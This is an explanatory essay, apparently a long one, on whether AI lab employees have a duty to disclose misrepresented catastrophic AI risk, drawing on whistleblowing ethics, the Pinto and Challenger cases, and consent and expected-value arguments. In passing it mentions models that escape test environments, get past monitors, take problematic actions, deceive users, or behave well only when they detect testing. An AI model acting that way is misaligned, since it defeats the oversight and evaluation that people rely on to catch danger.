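# Do AI lab employees owe the public or their families disclosure when AI risks are misrepresented?

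## What insiders know and what disclosure means

Frontier AI companies, or labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Some of their employees believe the technology could kill everyone, and some say their employers or colleagues describe the danger more mildly in public than in private. If so, employees may owe the public a fuller account, and they may owe their families one on separate grounds. Whether they do depends partly on moral theory, and also on what staff know, what companies have told people, and what happens when someone speaks up.

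In a hypothetical case, a researcher at an AI lab thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause the death of most people alive within ten years. She and her husband watch a company spokesman tell an interviewer that the risk is remote, and her husband is glad to hear it. She says nothing, partly because she signed a confidentiality agreement and partly because she cannot tell whether the spokesman was lying, repeating what his superiors told him, or giving his honest opinion.

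Her number is plausible. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, has publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026).

### What staff see before outsiders do

An insider is a current or former employee who knows things about a company that outsiders don't. Much of that knowledge concerns the models. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* reports that staff work with new models weeks before the public gets them, and see early training data on later ones months ahead. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful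 than anything the public can use and difficult to contain in internal tests. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Staff also hear about incidents before the public does. Mills reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) that in September 2026 the two companies and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models took steps an evaluator would consider problematic. Many had not become public. Most of the episodes had caused no known real-world harm, and some came from tests in which the companies were trying to provoke misbehaviour.

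Insiders may also see confidential documents. METR, an independent group that evaluates frontier models, reviewed some of Anthropic's. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the evidence that Anthropic shared in confidence, including an internal review of the company's risk report, results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up AI research, details of a staff survey, and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. An employee with access to such material can form a view of where the technology is heading that a newspaper reader cannot.

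It is debatable how much better insiders understand the risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) concluded that labs hold the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks, but also that developers alone cannot fully understand those risks. A researcher may know better than any outsider how a model has behaved recently, but be no better than anyone else at judging whether governments would react in time. Each employee's knowledge is also incomplete. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' participation, and hardly any employee knows what is happening at all four.

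Contracts and money discourage staff from sharing what they know. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) complained of confidentiality agreements so broad that people who signed them could raise concerns only with the companies. Some departing staff have also faced non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's, risking nearly $2 million in vested equity (shares he had already earned), according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. Owning shares can discourage staff from speaking even without such an agreement. As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, Nolan reported that it could be valued at nearly $2 trillion. An employee who holds stock in such a company may reduce the value of her own savings if she warns people about it.

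Confidentiality also has legitimate uses. It protects users' data and commercial secrets, and a detailed account of how a model escaped its test environment could help someone reproduce the escape.

### Belief, fact and the people who might hear them

The researcher could disclose beliefs or facts. Disclosure of belief means saying publicly how dangerous she thinks the technology is, without revealing confidential facts, as in "I think there is a one in ten chance that this kills most of us". Disclosure of fact means revealing non-public information, such as test results, incidents or internal decisions. She would be doing this if she said "our last model got past its monitor in four tests and we released it anyway". The distinction is not always clear. The results of an internal staff survey about risk, for example, are confidential facts about what staff believe.

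When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, he mostly disclosed what he believed. The journalist Ian Krietzberg objected that Coxon had revealed nothing non-public about either of the labs he had worked for, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). But his beliefs were news to outsiders. One Anthropic employee wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public," according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

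Beliefs are easier to disclose than specific test results, and some people disclose theirs while keeping their jobs. Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, posted his own warning in a personal capacity. But listeners can do little to check a belief, whereas a regulator told of a specific test result can ask to see the log.

What she can usefully say also depends on who is listening. A manager can rerun a test or delay a launch, and a board can overrule the manager. A regulator may have the power to demand documents and can keep them secret. A journalist can check the story against other sources before publishing it. Members of the public can vote or protest, but most could not use a technical log. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar distinction. They say that general information about risks can go to everyone without weakening security, but the details of a specific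 vulnerability should go first to those able to fix it. The law also protects some of these routes better than others.

A lab employee's husband can use what she tells him to make his own decisions about savings, work or children. For that he needs to know what she believes, and he rarely needs confidential facts. His claim on her would rest on a special duty, an obligation to particular people that arises from a relationship. Telling him would not be whistleblowing, because he cannot stop a training run, and whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to someone able to act on it.

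### Lying, misleading and keeping quiet

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as stating to another person something one believes is false, intending that person to believe it. By this definition, the spokesman lied if he privately shares the researcher's estimate, but not if he believes the risk is remote, however wrong he may be.

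He could also deceive viewers with a true statement, which philosophers call paltering. Suppose the interviewer asks about the next ten years, and he replies that today's models have very little chance of causing a catastrophe. The reply may be true, but viewers will still come away with a false idea of the future. Distinguishing present from future risk can be honest. CNN's *‘Gambling with our lives’* reports that Hubinger did so soon after his warning, when he pointed out that Anthropic's risk report gives present AI little chance of gaining that kind of power. The distinction becomes deceptive when a speaker answers a question about the future with a fact about the present and lets the audience miss the difference.

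Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* treats spin, partial truth and withholding information as separate concepts. Philosophers still disagree about whether lying is worse than misleading, according to the research index PhilPapers, so a company doesn't automatically earn moral credit for keeping each sentence literally true.

The researcher on the sofa said nothing, so by the traditional definition she did not lie, but she may still have deceived her husband. The philosophers Chisholm and Feehan held that people can deceive by omission, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their view with a similar case. Someone reads that your company's chief executive resigned for health reasons, and you let them go on believing it although you know the company forced him out. Other philosophers object that keeping someone ignorant is different from deceiving them. That objection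 is stronger when the husband has never thought about the matter than when he has just picked up a false belief from television.

However, calling her silence deception would not settle what she owes, because everyone leaves some false beliefs uncorrected and the dispute is about which ones a person must correct.

### When a public account grossly mischaracterises the risk

A gross mischaracterisation is a public account of risk so far from what the speaker or company believes or knows that it would seriously mislead a reasonable listener. Whether an account qualifies depends on how large the gap is, how much it matters to listeners' decisions, and whether the speaker knows about it.

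Measuring the gap requires comparing estimates of the same event over the same period, which is easy to get wrong. California's law on frontier AI, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. A looser and more common definition is a risk of mass death or comparable damage. A company that reports on "catastrophic risk" in the statutory sense and a researcher who fears extinction may be describing events that differ in scale by a factor of a hundred million.

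On importance, Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge with your family in the car. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone aboard. You would refuse if you knew the risk, so a driver who rounded it down to zero would be hiding a fact that would change your answer. By contrast, a speaker who says 10% while believing 12% has probably hidden nothing that would change a listener's mind. AI offers much more than five minutes, and some people might accept a real risk for its benefits, but they would need some idea of the odds to decide.

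The researcher's own 10% could also mislead. Inside a lab, such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out, but people outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. If she does speak, she should add that the number is a judgement rather than a measurement.

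A company's false statement about risk is a mischaracterisation rather than an error if the company knew better. Bommasani and colleagues recount how ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly framed such projections as uncertain or speculative. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute published a booklet that played down climate risk, six months after an engineer had warned its task force that warming could halt world economic growth. The comparison with AI is imperfect because later measurements bore out the oil companies' models, whereas labs mostly have the judgements of staff who disagree among themselves. But the oil cases show that one part of an organisation can know about a risk while another part addresses the public. If a spokesman sincerely repeats a claim that his executives disbelieve, the company has misled people even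 though he has not lied.

The California statute contains a rough legal counterpart to these tests. According to the AGORA text, a frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk unless the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Because the statement must also be reasonable, an honest but careless speaker could still break the law.

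Honest disagreement differs from concealment, because a company can overrate its own evidence without hiding what it believes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the section on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it objected to the sample size and framing of a staff survey. This is serious criticism, but it concerns the strength of the argument.

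Cautious wording is harder to judge. "We do not know how likely this is" is a fair answer from someone who does not know, and it leaves the listener free to suppose the worst. But Bommasani and colleagues describe how tobacco manufacturers also stressed uncertainty in the 1950s, while privately funding research that reinforced the evidence of harm. One useful check is whether a company that often says nobody has proved its models dangerous is as ready to admit that nobody has proved them safe.

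In the invented case, "remote" is a long way from 10%, on a matter that listeners plainly care about. The researcher does not know, though, whether the spokesman or his superiors hold an estimate like hers. Until she finds out, she can fairly tell people that she disagrees with him, but not yet that the company is deceiving them.

### The duty-to-disclose argument

The duty-to-disclose argument holds that an insider who knows of a grave, misrepresented danger, and can help by revealing it, has an obligation to do so. It has five premises:

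1. The danger is grave.
2. Public accounts seriously misrepresent it.
3. The insider has good grounds for thinking so, which the public lacks.
4. Disclosure could help, at a cost the insider can bear.
5. No stronger obligation forbids it.

Deciding whether employees owe disclosure takes several kinds of evidence. Tests, incidents and forecasts help show how grave the danger is, but moral theory is needed to decide how heavily a small chance of an enormous loss should count. Establishing misrepresentation requires comparing what companies tell the public, including in the prospectuses they must publish before selling shares, with what the people making those statements believed at the time. Company documents, staff surveys and testimony provide the evidence for this comparison. Case histories and studies of whistleblowing help show whether disclosure works and what its drawbacks are. Competing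 obligations come from promises, contracts and statutes, and also from the harm that a leak might do.

If the researcher's 10% estimate rests on published papers, the public already has her evidence, and the third premise seems to fail. A defender of the argument can reply that outsiders still don't know that the people building these systems believe this about them. That is a good reason for her to disclose her belief, but not to leak a document.

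So the argument has to be assessed separately for each thing she might disclose and each person she might tell. It could require her to show a set of test logs to the board but not to send them to a newspaper. Where it fails, she may still be free to speak, and she may have a duty to speak on other grounds. If her work helped build the system, one ground could be complicity, since a person can share responsibility for a wrong by contributing to it. Her husband might be entitled to know what she thinks even if the spokesman had told the exact truth.

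## When preventing harm makes disclosure a duty

The simplest reason to disclose a danger is that doing so might prevent harm. Most people accept that someone who can stop a serious harm without sacrificing much should do so. Business ethicists have worked for more than forty years on how this applies to employees who learn that their company's product is dangerous, and many start from an account by the philosopher Richard De George. Under his account, the researcher who watched the spokesman on television may well be free to say what she thinks, but she probably has no duty to.

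### De George's five conditions

De George offered his conditions as a rule of thumb for engineers and other workers in large corporations. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, gives the wording. Workers may go public with information about a product's safety if:

1. the product will do "serious and considerable" harm;
2. they have made their concerns known to their superiors; and
3. having got no satisfaction from their immediate superiors, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

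They have an obligation to go public only if two further things are true:

4. they have documented evidence that would convince "a reasonable, impartial observer" that they are right and the company's policy is wrong; and
5. there is strong evidence that publicity "will in fact prevent" the harm.

On this view, going public is permitted only under certain conditions because it is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, many business ethicists think employees owe their firms some loyalty, although others see a job as an exchange of labour for money that creates no such duty. Employees have usually also promised to keep the firm's secrets. *Corporate whistleblowing* (Novakovic, 2023) points out that signing a confidentiality agreement makes such a promise, and that someone who breaks a promise for a good reason can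 still have something to make up for. Innocent colleagues may also lose their jobs.

Summaries of De George often confuse permission with obligation. Ethics Sage's *When Should You Blow the Whistle* lists all five of his conditions as conditions of permission, which would mean that an employee who can't prove her case does wrong by speaking. On De George's own wording, she does nothing wrong by speaking but has no duty to do so.

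A looser version, in TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, makes a duty to disclose easier to establish. The employee has to use only as many internal procedures as are reasonable given the danger to others and her own safety. She also needs only good reason to believe that disclosure will probably prevent the harm without unreasonable sacrifice, rather than strong evidence that it will succeed.

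### The Ford Pinto

De George set out the conditions in a 1981 article about the Pinto, a small car that Ford began making in 1970. Its fuel tank sat between the rear axle and the bumper, as it did in most American cars of that size. Ford's crash tests showed that the tank could leak after a fairly slow rear-end collision. In 1973 Ford staff wrote a memo for the federal safety regulator, which was considering stricter rules on fuel leaks. They estimated that changes costing $11 a vehicle, or $137 million in all, would prevent 180 deaths and 180 serious injuries a year. They valued preventing those deaths and injuries at $49.5 million.

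The magazine *Mother Jones* publicised the memo in August 1977 as evidence that Ford had traded lives for money. The regulator opened an investigation within days, and in June 1978 Ford recalled 1.5 million cars. De George nevertheless concluded that Ford's engineers had no duty to go public. In his view, they owed management their honest assessment of the car's safety but had no obligation to insist that management accept it.

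The case supports two opposite lessons about publicity. Publicity worked after a quieter approach had failed in 1974, when the regulator rejected a recall petition for lack of evidence. But the story the public heard was badly wrong. The memo dealt with rollovers in vehicles from every manufacturer, not with Pintos hit from behind. *Mother Jones* put the deaths at 500 to 900, while the regulator found 27 in rear-impact crashes that led to fires. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz later showed that the Pinto's overall record on fatal fires was about average, though somewhat worse than that of other small cars for fires after rear impacts.

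So De George had good reason to ask for evidence that would persuade an impartial person. A lab employee who gave a newspaper one alarming test log could start a similar story, especially if readers thought the model had misbehaved in ordinary use when testers had deliberately provoked the misbehaviour.

### An AI researcher's case

De George wrote of harm that a product "will" do, whereas the researcher thinks the catastrophe has only a 10% chance of happening. She may also be worrying about a model that nobody has built yet and that a rival might build first. These differences matter less than they seem to. The Pinto's harm was also a matter of probability. Any particular owner had a minute chance of burning to death, and the harm was close to certain only because Ford sold so many cars. With AI, everyone shares one outcome, so nobody can count early victims and work out a rate. That makes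 the risk harder to measure but no less serious, just as an airline could not excuse a one-in-ten chance of a crash by saying that the plane would probably land.

An employee can easily report to a superior, but the report may be pointless if it says only that AI might kill everyone. A manager at a frontier lab has heard that already and may agree. The manager may not know that a spokesman called the risk remote when members of the company's own staff put it at 10%. If the employee asks the company to correct that statement, she will learn from its answer whether it made a mistake or means to mislead.

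Some companies provide formal channels for raising concerns. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's promise that employees can report concerns about its AI safety framework anonymously and with protection from retaliation. De George would have an employee go on to the board, which could take months. If a dangerous launch is a week away, TU Delft's looser wording lets her skip steps.

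She can also go to the authorities after trying the board and before going to the newspapers. Under *Responsibility Public Safety*, a ruling from the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an engineer who has failed to resolve a problem inside the company should warn it of his intentions, then notify the client and the responsible authorities. In another case, NSPE required only a good-faith belief that a product raised safety concerns before a former employee took the matter to a government agency. This is a much lower standard of evidence than De George's, and reasonably so, because an agency can investigate before anyone panics. But the society's code doesn't bind most AI researchers, and there may be no authority with power to act. As Bommasani and colleagues note, a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may be taking a clear risk without breaking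 any law.

These steps matter most when the researcher discloses facts. If she only says what she believes, she reveals no secret and breaks no promise of confidentiality, so she has much less to justify. It would be strange to require her to petition the board before telling a neighbour that her work frightens her.

#### Evidence that is partly judgement

The demand for documents is a much bigger obstacle. A log can show that a model got out of its test environment, but no document can show that the chance of human extinction is 10% rather than 1%. Her figure depends on her judgment of how fast the models will improve, whether safety research will keep up and how governments will react. Impartial observers who read everything she has read would still disagree with one another.

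*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a similar problem in law. A whistleblower may have to prove a "substantial and specific danger", but the nature and timing of AI risks are hard to establish in advance, and experts' assessments vary widely. One proposed remedy would protect anyone who reasonably believes that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. As a moral test, the researcher could meet this more easily than De George's, but so could someone whose sincere and reasonable belief is mistaken.

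It is hard for the employee to document that the technology is extremely dangerous. It may be much easier to document that the people running the company think it is and told the public otherwise, because emails, minutes and staff surveys could prove this to someone who has no opinion about AI. If she has such documents, she may satisfy the evidence condition for the misrepresentation even though she can't satisfy it for the danger.

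Häggström argues that the burden of proof should fall on developers, who should have to show convincingly before release that the risk is small. He also argues that their tests cannot show this, because no finite set of tests covers everything users will try, and a capable model might behave well only because it can tell it is being tested. He quotes OpenAI's technical report on its 2023 model GPT-4, which concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating on its own and that the risks needed further research. If Häggström is right about the burden of proof, an employee could show that a release was unjustified without showing that it would lead to disaster. De George's test allows this argument, since the observer must agree that the company's policy is wrong, and launching a product without adequate evidence of its safety may be wrong in itself.

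#### One voice among many

The researcher almost certainly does not meet the success condition. No one could have strong evidence that a single employee's statement will prevent human extinction, or even come close to meeting TU Delft's weaker standard that it "probably" will. More generally, *Don't Blow the Whistle!* describes open disclosure to those in authority as usually disastrous for both the whistleblower and the cause.

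But the condition treats prevention as all or nothing, which suits a faulty fuel tank better than a risk that many decisions raise or lower. It also fails when many people know the same thing. Suppose a thousand researchers could bring about a law by speaking together, but none could do it alone. Each can truthfully say that her own statement won't prevent the harm, so under De George's rule none of them has to speak, and the law never passes. A sensible fix is to ask whether a researcher's disclosure would make the harm appreciably less likely, taking into account what others would probably do alongside her. She would then have a reason to find out whether colleagues would sign a joint statement before deciding that speaking is useless.

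### Davis's three paradoxes and the Challenger disaster

Michael Davis argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that De George's account, which he called the standard theory, has trouble with ordinary whistleblowers too. He thought it conflicted with the known facts in too many cases to dismiss as exceptions. He called his three main objections the paradoxes of burden, missing harm and failure.

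The paradox of burden is that the theory's duty would hardly ever apply to the people the theory is supposed to describe. The theory rests on the modest idea that people should prevent serious harm when doing so requires little sacrifice, but real whistleblowers lose jobs, friends and savings.

The paradox of missing harm is that many admired whistleblowers weren't preventing harm in the theory's sense. Davis's test case is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle. Boisjoly had warned for months that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints could fail in cold weather. According to *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics*, Thiokol advised NASA by teleconference the night before the shuttle Challenger's launch not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. NASA managers challenged the analysis and complained that Thiokol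 was in effect introducing new launch criteria so late. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the advice. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

Boisjoly's protests that night were internal dissent because they went to his own managers and their client. He became a whistleblower after the crew had died, when he told a presidential commission what the managers had known. Even if his testimony prevented a falsified record, Davis argued, calling such a record a "harm" stretches the word until it means little more than "moral wrong".

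The paradox of failure follows from the success condition. Whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they warn about, so few can have had good reason to expect that they would. If so, the theory implies that hardly any had a duty to speak.

Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, rejected all three and held that the supposed paradoxes come from misunderstanding the received view or misreading its model cases, including Challenger and the Pinto. A defender of De George can argue this in some detail.

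Under the theory, whistleblowing can be admirable without being obligatory. People for whom speaking out would be a ruinous burden may do so but need not. This fits people's tendency to call whistleblowers heroes, a word they don't use for someone who only met an obligation.

Boisjoly's testimony could still prevent harm, because NASA intended to fly the shuttle again. If the inquiry had blamed a freak accident and never heard that managers had overridden their engineers, the next crew might have faced the same danger. Davis could reply that the commission would have found the faulty seal without Boisjoly. It probably would have, but it is less obvious that it would have found out how the decision to launch was made.

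Even if disclosure fails to prevent harm, an employee's decision should be judged by the evidence she had when she made it. In 1977, for example, a Ford employee could reasonably have expected publicity to bring about a recall of the Pinto, because the company could fix the cars and a regulator could require it to.

Davis's own theory holds that the point of whistleblowing is to avoid complicity. Kline's main complaint about it also supports the harm-prevention view. Governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers even though disclosure can damage a company's reputation, put its workers out of a job and lose its shareholders money. Kline thought Davis could not explain this support, but it makes good sense if the public wants to be protected from harm.

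With these replies, the theory avoids contradiction, but only because it creates few duties. If De George's conditions are right, most lab employees who fear an AI catastrophe are permitted but not obliged to speak out. Davis described the standard theory's conditions as sufficient rather than necessary, and on that reading an employee who doesn't meet them might still have a duty on some other ground. De George's wording is stricter, since he wrote that his two extra conditions "have to be fulfilled" before there is an obligation to go public.

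Challenger also shows the risk of relying on individuals. The engineers did roughly what De George's early steps require, in the few hours they had, but the shuttle flew anyway. *NASA Virtue Ethics* (2020) describes two reactions to such cases. Some writers want organisations to make ethical conduct easier, so that nobody has to be a moral hero. Others think individuals need more accountability, because large organisations spread responsibility so thinly that people can evade it. Both concerns would apply to a lab where a thousand worried employees each waited for someone more senior to speak.

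### The duty to rescue and its limit

A more general duty to rescue underlies De George's conditions. The philosopher Peter Singer gave the standard example in 1972. You walk past a shallow pond and see a child drowning. You obviously ought to wade in and save her, even though it will ruin your clothes. You are obliged because you can prevent something terrible by giving up very little, even though you did not push her in and have no special relationship with her.

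Few people think you must dive into a flooded river to save someone if you would probably drown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same limit to whistleblowers: people don't have to make huge personal sacrifices for others, even to protect important interests. Its example is Tyler Shultz, who reported fraud at the blood-testing company Theranos. The company's lawyers pursued him and his family, costing them hundreds of thousands of dollars.

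Jeff Morris spent five years trying to get the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and the financial regulator to deal with planners who were giving harmful advice to elderly and vulnerable customers. In 2013 he went to the media. According to Novakovic, the bank fired him, his family left him under the financial strain, and he developed post-traumatic stress disorder. His disclosure helped trigger a national inquiry into the industry. With such cases in mind, Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, asks whether whistleblowing is better seen as going beyond the call of duty.

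This limit is harder to defend when everyone might die. If an engineer could save all 8 billion people alive, for certain, by giving up her career and her house, hardly anyone would say that she may decline because the sacrifice is too great. So the sacrifice that morality can demand seems to grow with the good it would do. In 1982 the philosopher Samuel Scheffler suggested that each person may give her own interests more weight than an impartial observer would, but only up to some multiple. On this view, a large enough benefit to others outweighs even a career.

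Unlike that engineer, a lab researcher who sacrifices something to speak changes the odds only slightly. How much she must give up should depend on the size of that change and on the stakes. If speaking would do nothing, she has no duty to lose her job over it, however many lives the technology threatens. Even a danger that could kill everyone doesn't override every excuse, because her duty also depends on how much she can reduce that danger.

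The limit also excuses the researcher only from disclosures that would require a large sacrifice. Leaking documents could end her career and perhaps put her in prison. But asking her employer to correct a television interview, or saying in a personal capacity that she disagrees with it, may lead only to an uncomfortable conversation. If doing so has a fair chance of helping, the ordinary duty to rescue already requires it, without any theory about extreme stakes.

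### The chance to refuse a risk

A surgeon must tell a patient that an operation carries a 1% chance of death, even if the surgeon is sure the patient will agree to it, because the patient has a right to refuse. Such a right could justify a duty to disclose even if disclosure would prevent nothing, so the duty would not have to meet De George's success condition.

Häggström applies this idea to AI. His reckless taxi driver at least asks the passengers before trying to jump the bridge. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, he writes, has asked few or none of the 8 billion people whose lives he may be risking. But Häggström thinks medical consent transfers badly to large technical projects. Giving every affected person a veto would let a single objector stop any project that touched many people, and the progress that made societies rich would halt. Without vetoes, though, some people bear a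 risk they would have refused. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it inappropriate to call this arrangement informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out.

Häggström's alternative is collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Voters would need some idea of the odds, because they differ in how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has put his limit at a 2% chance of extinction, which he calls his Faust parameter. A voter with the same limit would support continuing AI development at a 1% risk and stopping it at 10%, so a spokesman who calls the risk "remote" could change her vote.

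A limit like Aaronson's is also easy to misapply. Häggström warns that if each new model is allowed a 2% risk of causing human extinction, the risks add up. If the risks are independent, extinction becomes more likely than not after 35 releases (0.98^35 ≈ 0.49). Agreeing to the risk of one model therefore doesn't mean agreeing to the combined risk of the whole series.

The consent argument applies less strongly to an individual employee than to her company, because the company imposes the risk and so has the primary duty to inform people. Company leaders have also told the public something about the risk already. In 2023, Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a figure of 10 to 25%. A researcher at Anthropic who now says 10% adds little to what her boss has already said on a podcast. She adds much more when the company's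 recent statements are milder than its leaders' real views, or when listeners have come to assume that the old warnings were marketing. In those cases, voters need her estimate and her reasons.

### Multiplying small chances by enormous stakes

Some people who fear extinction argue that even a tiny chance of preventing it creates a strong duty to speak. This argument is easiest to judge with numbers, so the following example uses invented figures.

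Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive, and that if the researcher speaks publicly she lowers this risk by one part in a million. The risk falls from 10% to 9.99999%. The expected number of lives saved is the risk, times the relative reduction, times the number of people:

0.10 × 0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800

The 800 lives are an expected value. There is a one-in-ten-million chance that her speaking saves everybody, and otherwise it saves nobody. Saving 800 people for certain would be worth a great deal of personal sacrifice, but she can't count on saving anyone. The same chance is worth almost nothing to her as protection for her own life.

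The result also assumes that speaking can only help, and it might do damage. An alarming statement could persuade investors or governments that the technology is powerful enough to race for, or it could get cautious people dismissed and leave reckless ones in charge. If she thinks it equally likely that she will lower the risk by one part in a million or raise it by the same amount, the sum becomes:

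(0.5 × 800) − (0.5 × 800) = 0

The enormous stakes no longer help her decide whether to speak, because they multiply the possible damage as much as the possible benefit. If she is 60% confident that speaking helps, the expected gain is 160 lives, but if she is only 40% confident, the expected loss is 160. She should therefore focus on finding out whether disclosure would help or harm, and on choosing a form of it that is less likely to backfire. Uncertainty about the effect doesn't favor silence over speech, since staying silent has consequences too.

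Even when the direction is clear, many philosophers distrust calculations of this kind. Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem with a story he called Pascal's mugging. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for your wallet and promises to repay you tomorrow with some fantastic benefit. You think he is almost certainly lying, so he raises the promise until the reward, multiplied by the tiny probability you give to his keeping it, exceeds the value of the wallet. If you decide by expected value alone, you must hand it over, and anyone who promises a large enough reward can control you.

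Häggström calculates that releasing a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would cause 8,000 expected deaths. He takes this figure seriously but declines to call the release forbidden on that ground alone. Including future generations, which Bostrom conservatively estimates at 10 million billion people, raises the figure to 10 billion. With Bostrom's larger estimates, even a probability of one in 10³⁰ yields trillions of expected deaths. Häggström remarks that anyone who took such calculations literally could not cross the street, since crossing might set off a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe.

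The obvious remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but this has problems too. Suppose a thousand researchers each have a one-in-ten-million chance of averting extinction, and their effects add up. Together they have a one-in-ten-thousand chance, worth 800,000 expected lives. If the threshold fell between those two figures, each researcher would ignore their own chance even though the group's combined chance would count. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in 2024 that any theory that ranks prospects consistently must either rank tiny chances of vast gains above sure benefits, or sometimes favor giving up an enormously larger gain to avoid a minute increase in the risk of getting nothing.

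The researcher's 10% is high enough to give governments and companies that could cut it by a tenth an ordinary reason to act, without relying on Pascal's wager. Her own chance of influencing the outcome is tiny, and it is the least reliable figure in the calculation because she has no data to tell one in a million from one in a billion. It would be unwise to give up a career, or publish details that could help someone misuse a model, based on such an unreliable figure. The figure hardly matters if she is only considering a signed statement of her views, because a modest chance of helping someone understand the risk is enough to justify an afternoon's work.

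## What working at the company adds to the duty

The duty to prevent harm would fall on anyone who knew about the danger, including a cleaner who found a safety report in a bin. A lab employee may have a further reason to speak, because her own work may be helping to cause the danger or hide it. We usually have a stronger duty to avoid doing harm than to prevent it. For example, you may not rob a stranger to protect your savings, even though you needn't spend those savings to rescue him from poverty.

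### Davis's complicity theory

Davis built his alternative to De George's account on this difference. He took the whistleblower's obligation "to derive from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm", as Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes him. Under the theory he set out in 1996, an employee must reveal what she knows to the public, or to someone who can act for it, if:

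1. what she would reveal comes from her work for an organisation;
2. she belongs to the organisation voluntarily;
3. she believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is doing something seriously wrong;
4. she believes that her work will contribute to the wrong, more or less directly, if she doesn't reveal what she knows;
5. she has good grounds for both beliefs; and
6. both beliefs are true.

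The theory excuses the cleaner, whose work contributes almost nothing to the danger, and anyone the organisation forces to work for it. If an employee speaks out on good grounds but turns out to be mistaken, she had no duty to speak, because there was no wrong for her to be part of. She still has a good excuse for having spoken.

For Davis, the duty to disclose doesn't depend on whether disclosure can prevent the harm. Roger Boisjoly could no longer save Challenger's crew when he testified, but if he had kept quiet, his own work on the booster rockets would have helped support a false account of why they died. Davis thinks that was enough to oblige him to testify.

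Most whistleblowers are insiders, as the complicity theory assumes. In at least 90% of the cases in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), they worked for the organisation that had done wrong. But employees haven't necessarily contributed to their company's misconduct. A payroll clerk at a chemical firm might learn about illegal dumping without having helped with it. The complicity theory would give her no duty, yet most people would still expect her to tell someone. So complicity can add to the ordinary duty to prevent harm, but it can't replace it.

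Applying the theory to an AI lab requires deciding what the company is doing wrong. Building the technology might itself be wrong, but an employee can think the danger is grave without believing that, because she may accept her employer's argument that a less careful rival would otherwise build it first. Misleading the public about the risk is wrong on almost any view, whether or not anyone should be building the technology. So the theory supports a firmer conclusion about hiding the danger than about creating it.

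### Four employees at one lab

Suppose four people at the same lab each put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. They have learned that the executives privately agree, so they know the company is misleading viewers when its spokesman calls the risk "remote" on television.

The first is an engineer who works on pre-training, the early stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. She helps to make the models dangerous but has nothing to do with television interviews. If the wrong lies in building the models, going public won't end her part in it, because she will still be making the next one more capable. To stop contributing, she would have to leave or change jobs. Under the theory, she still has a duty to speak, because that duty depends only on whether she will contribute if she stays silent. Speaking achieves more if the wrong lies in exposing people to a risk that nobody has told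 them about, because telling them removes part of the wrong even if training continues.

An alignment researcher's work can also support a false claim, much as Boisjoly's might have, though she seems less complicit because she is trying to make the models safe. Suppose the spokesman cites her paper as proof that the company can catch a model that deceives its users, but she expects the method to fail on more capable models. She can correct this without revealing confidential facts by saying publicly what the paper doesn't show, and few other people could do so with as much authority.

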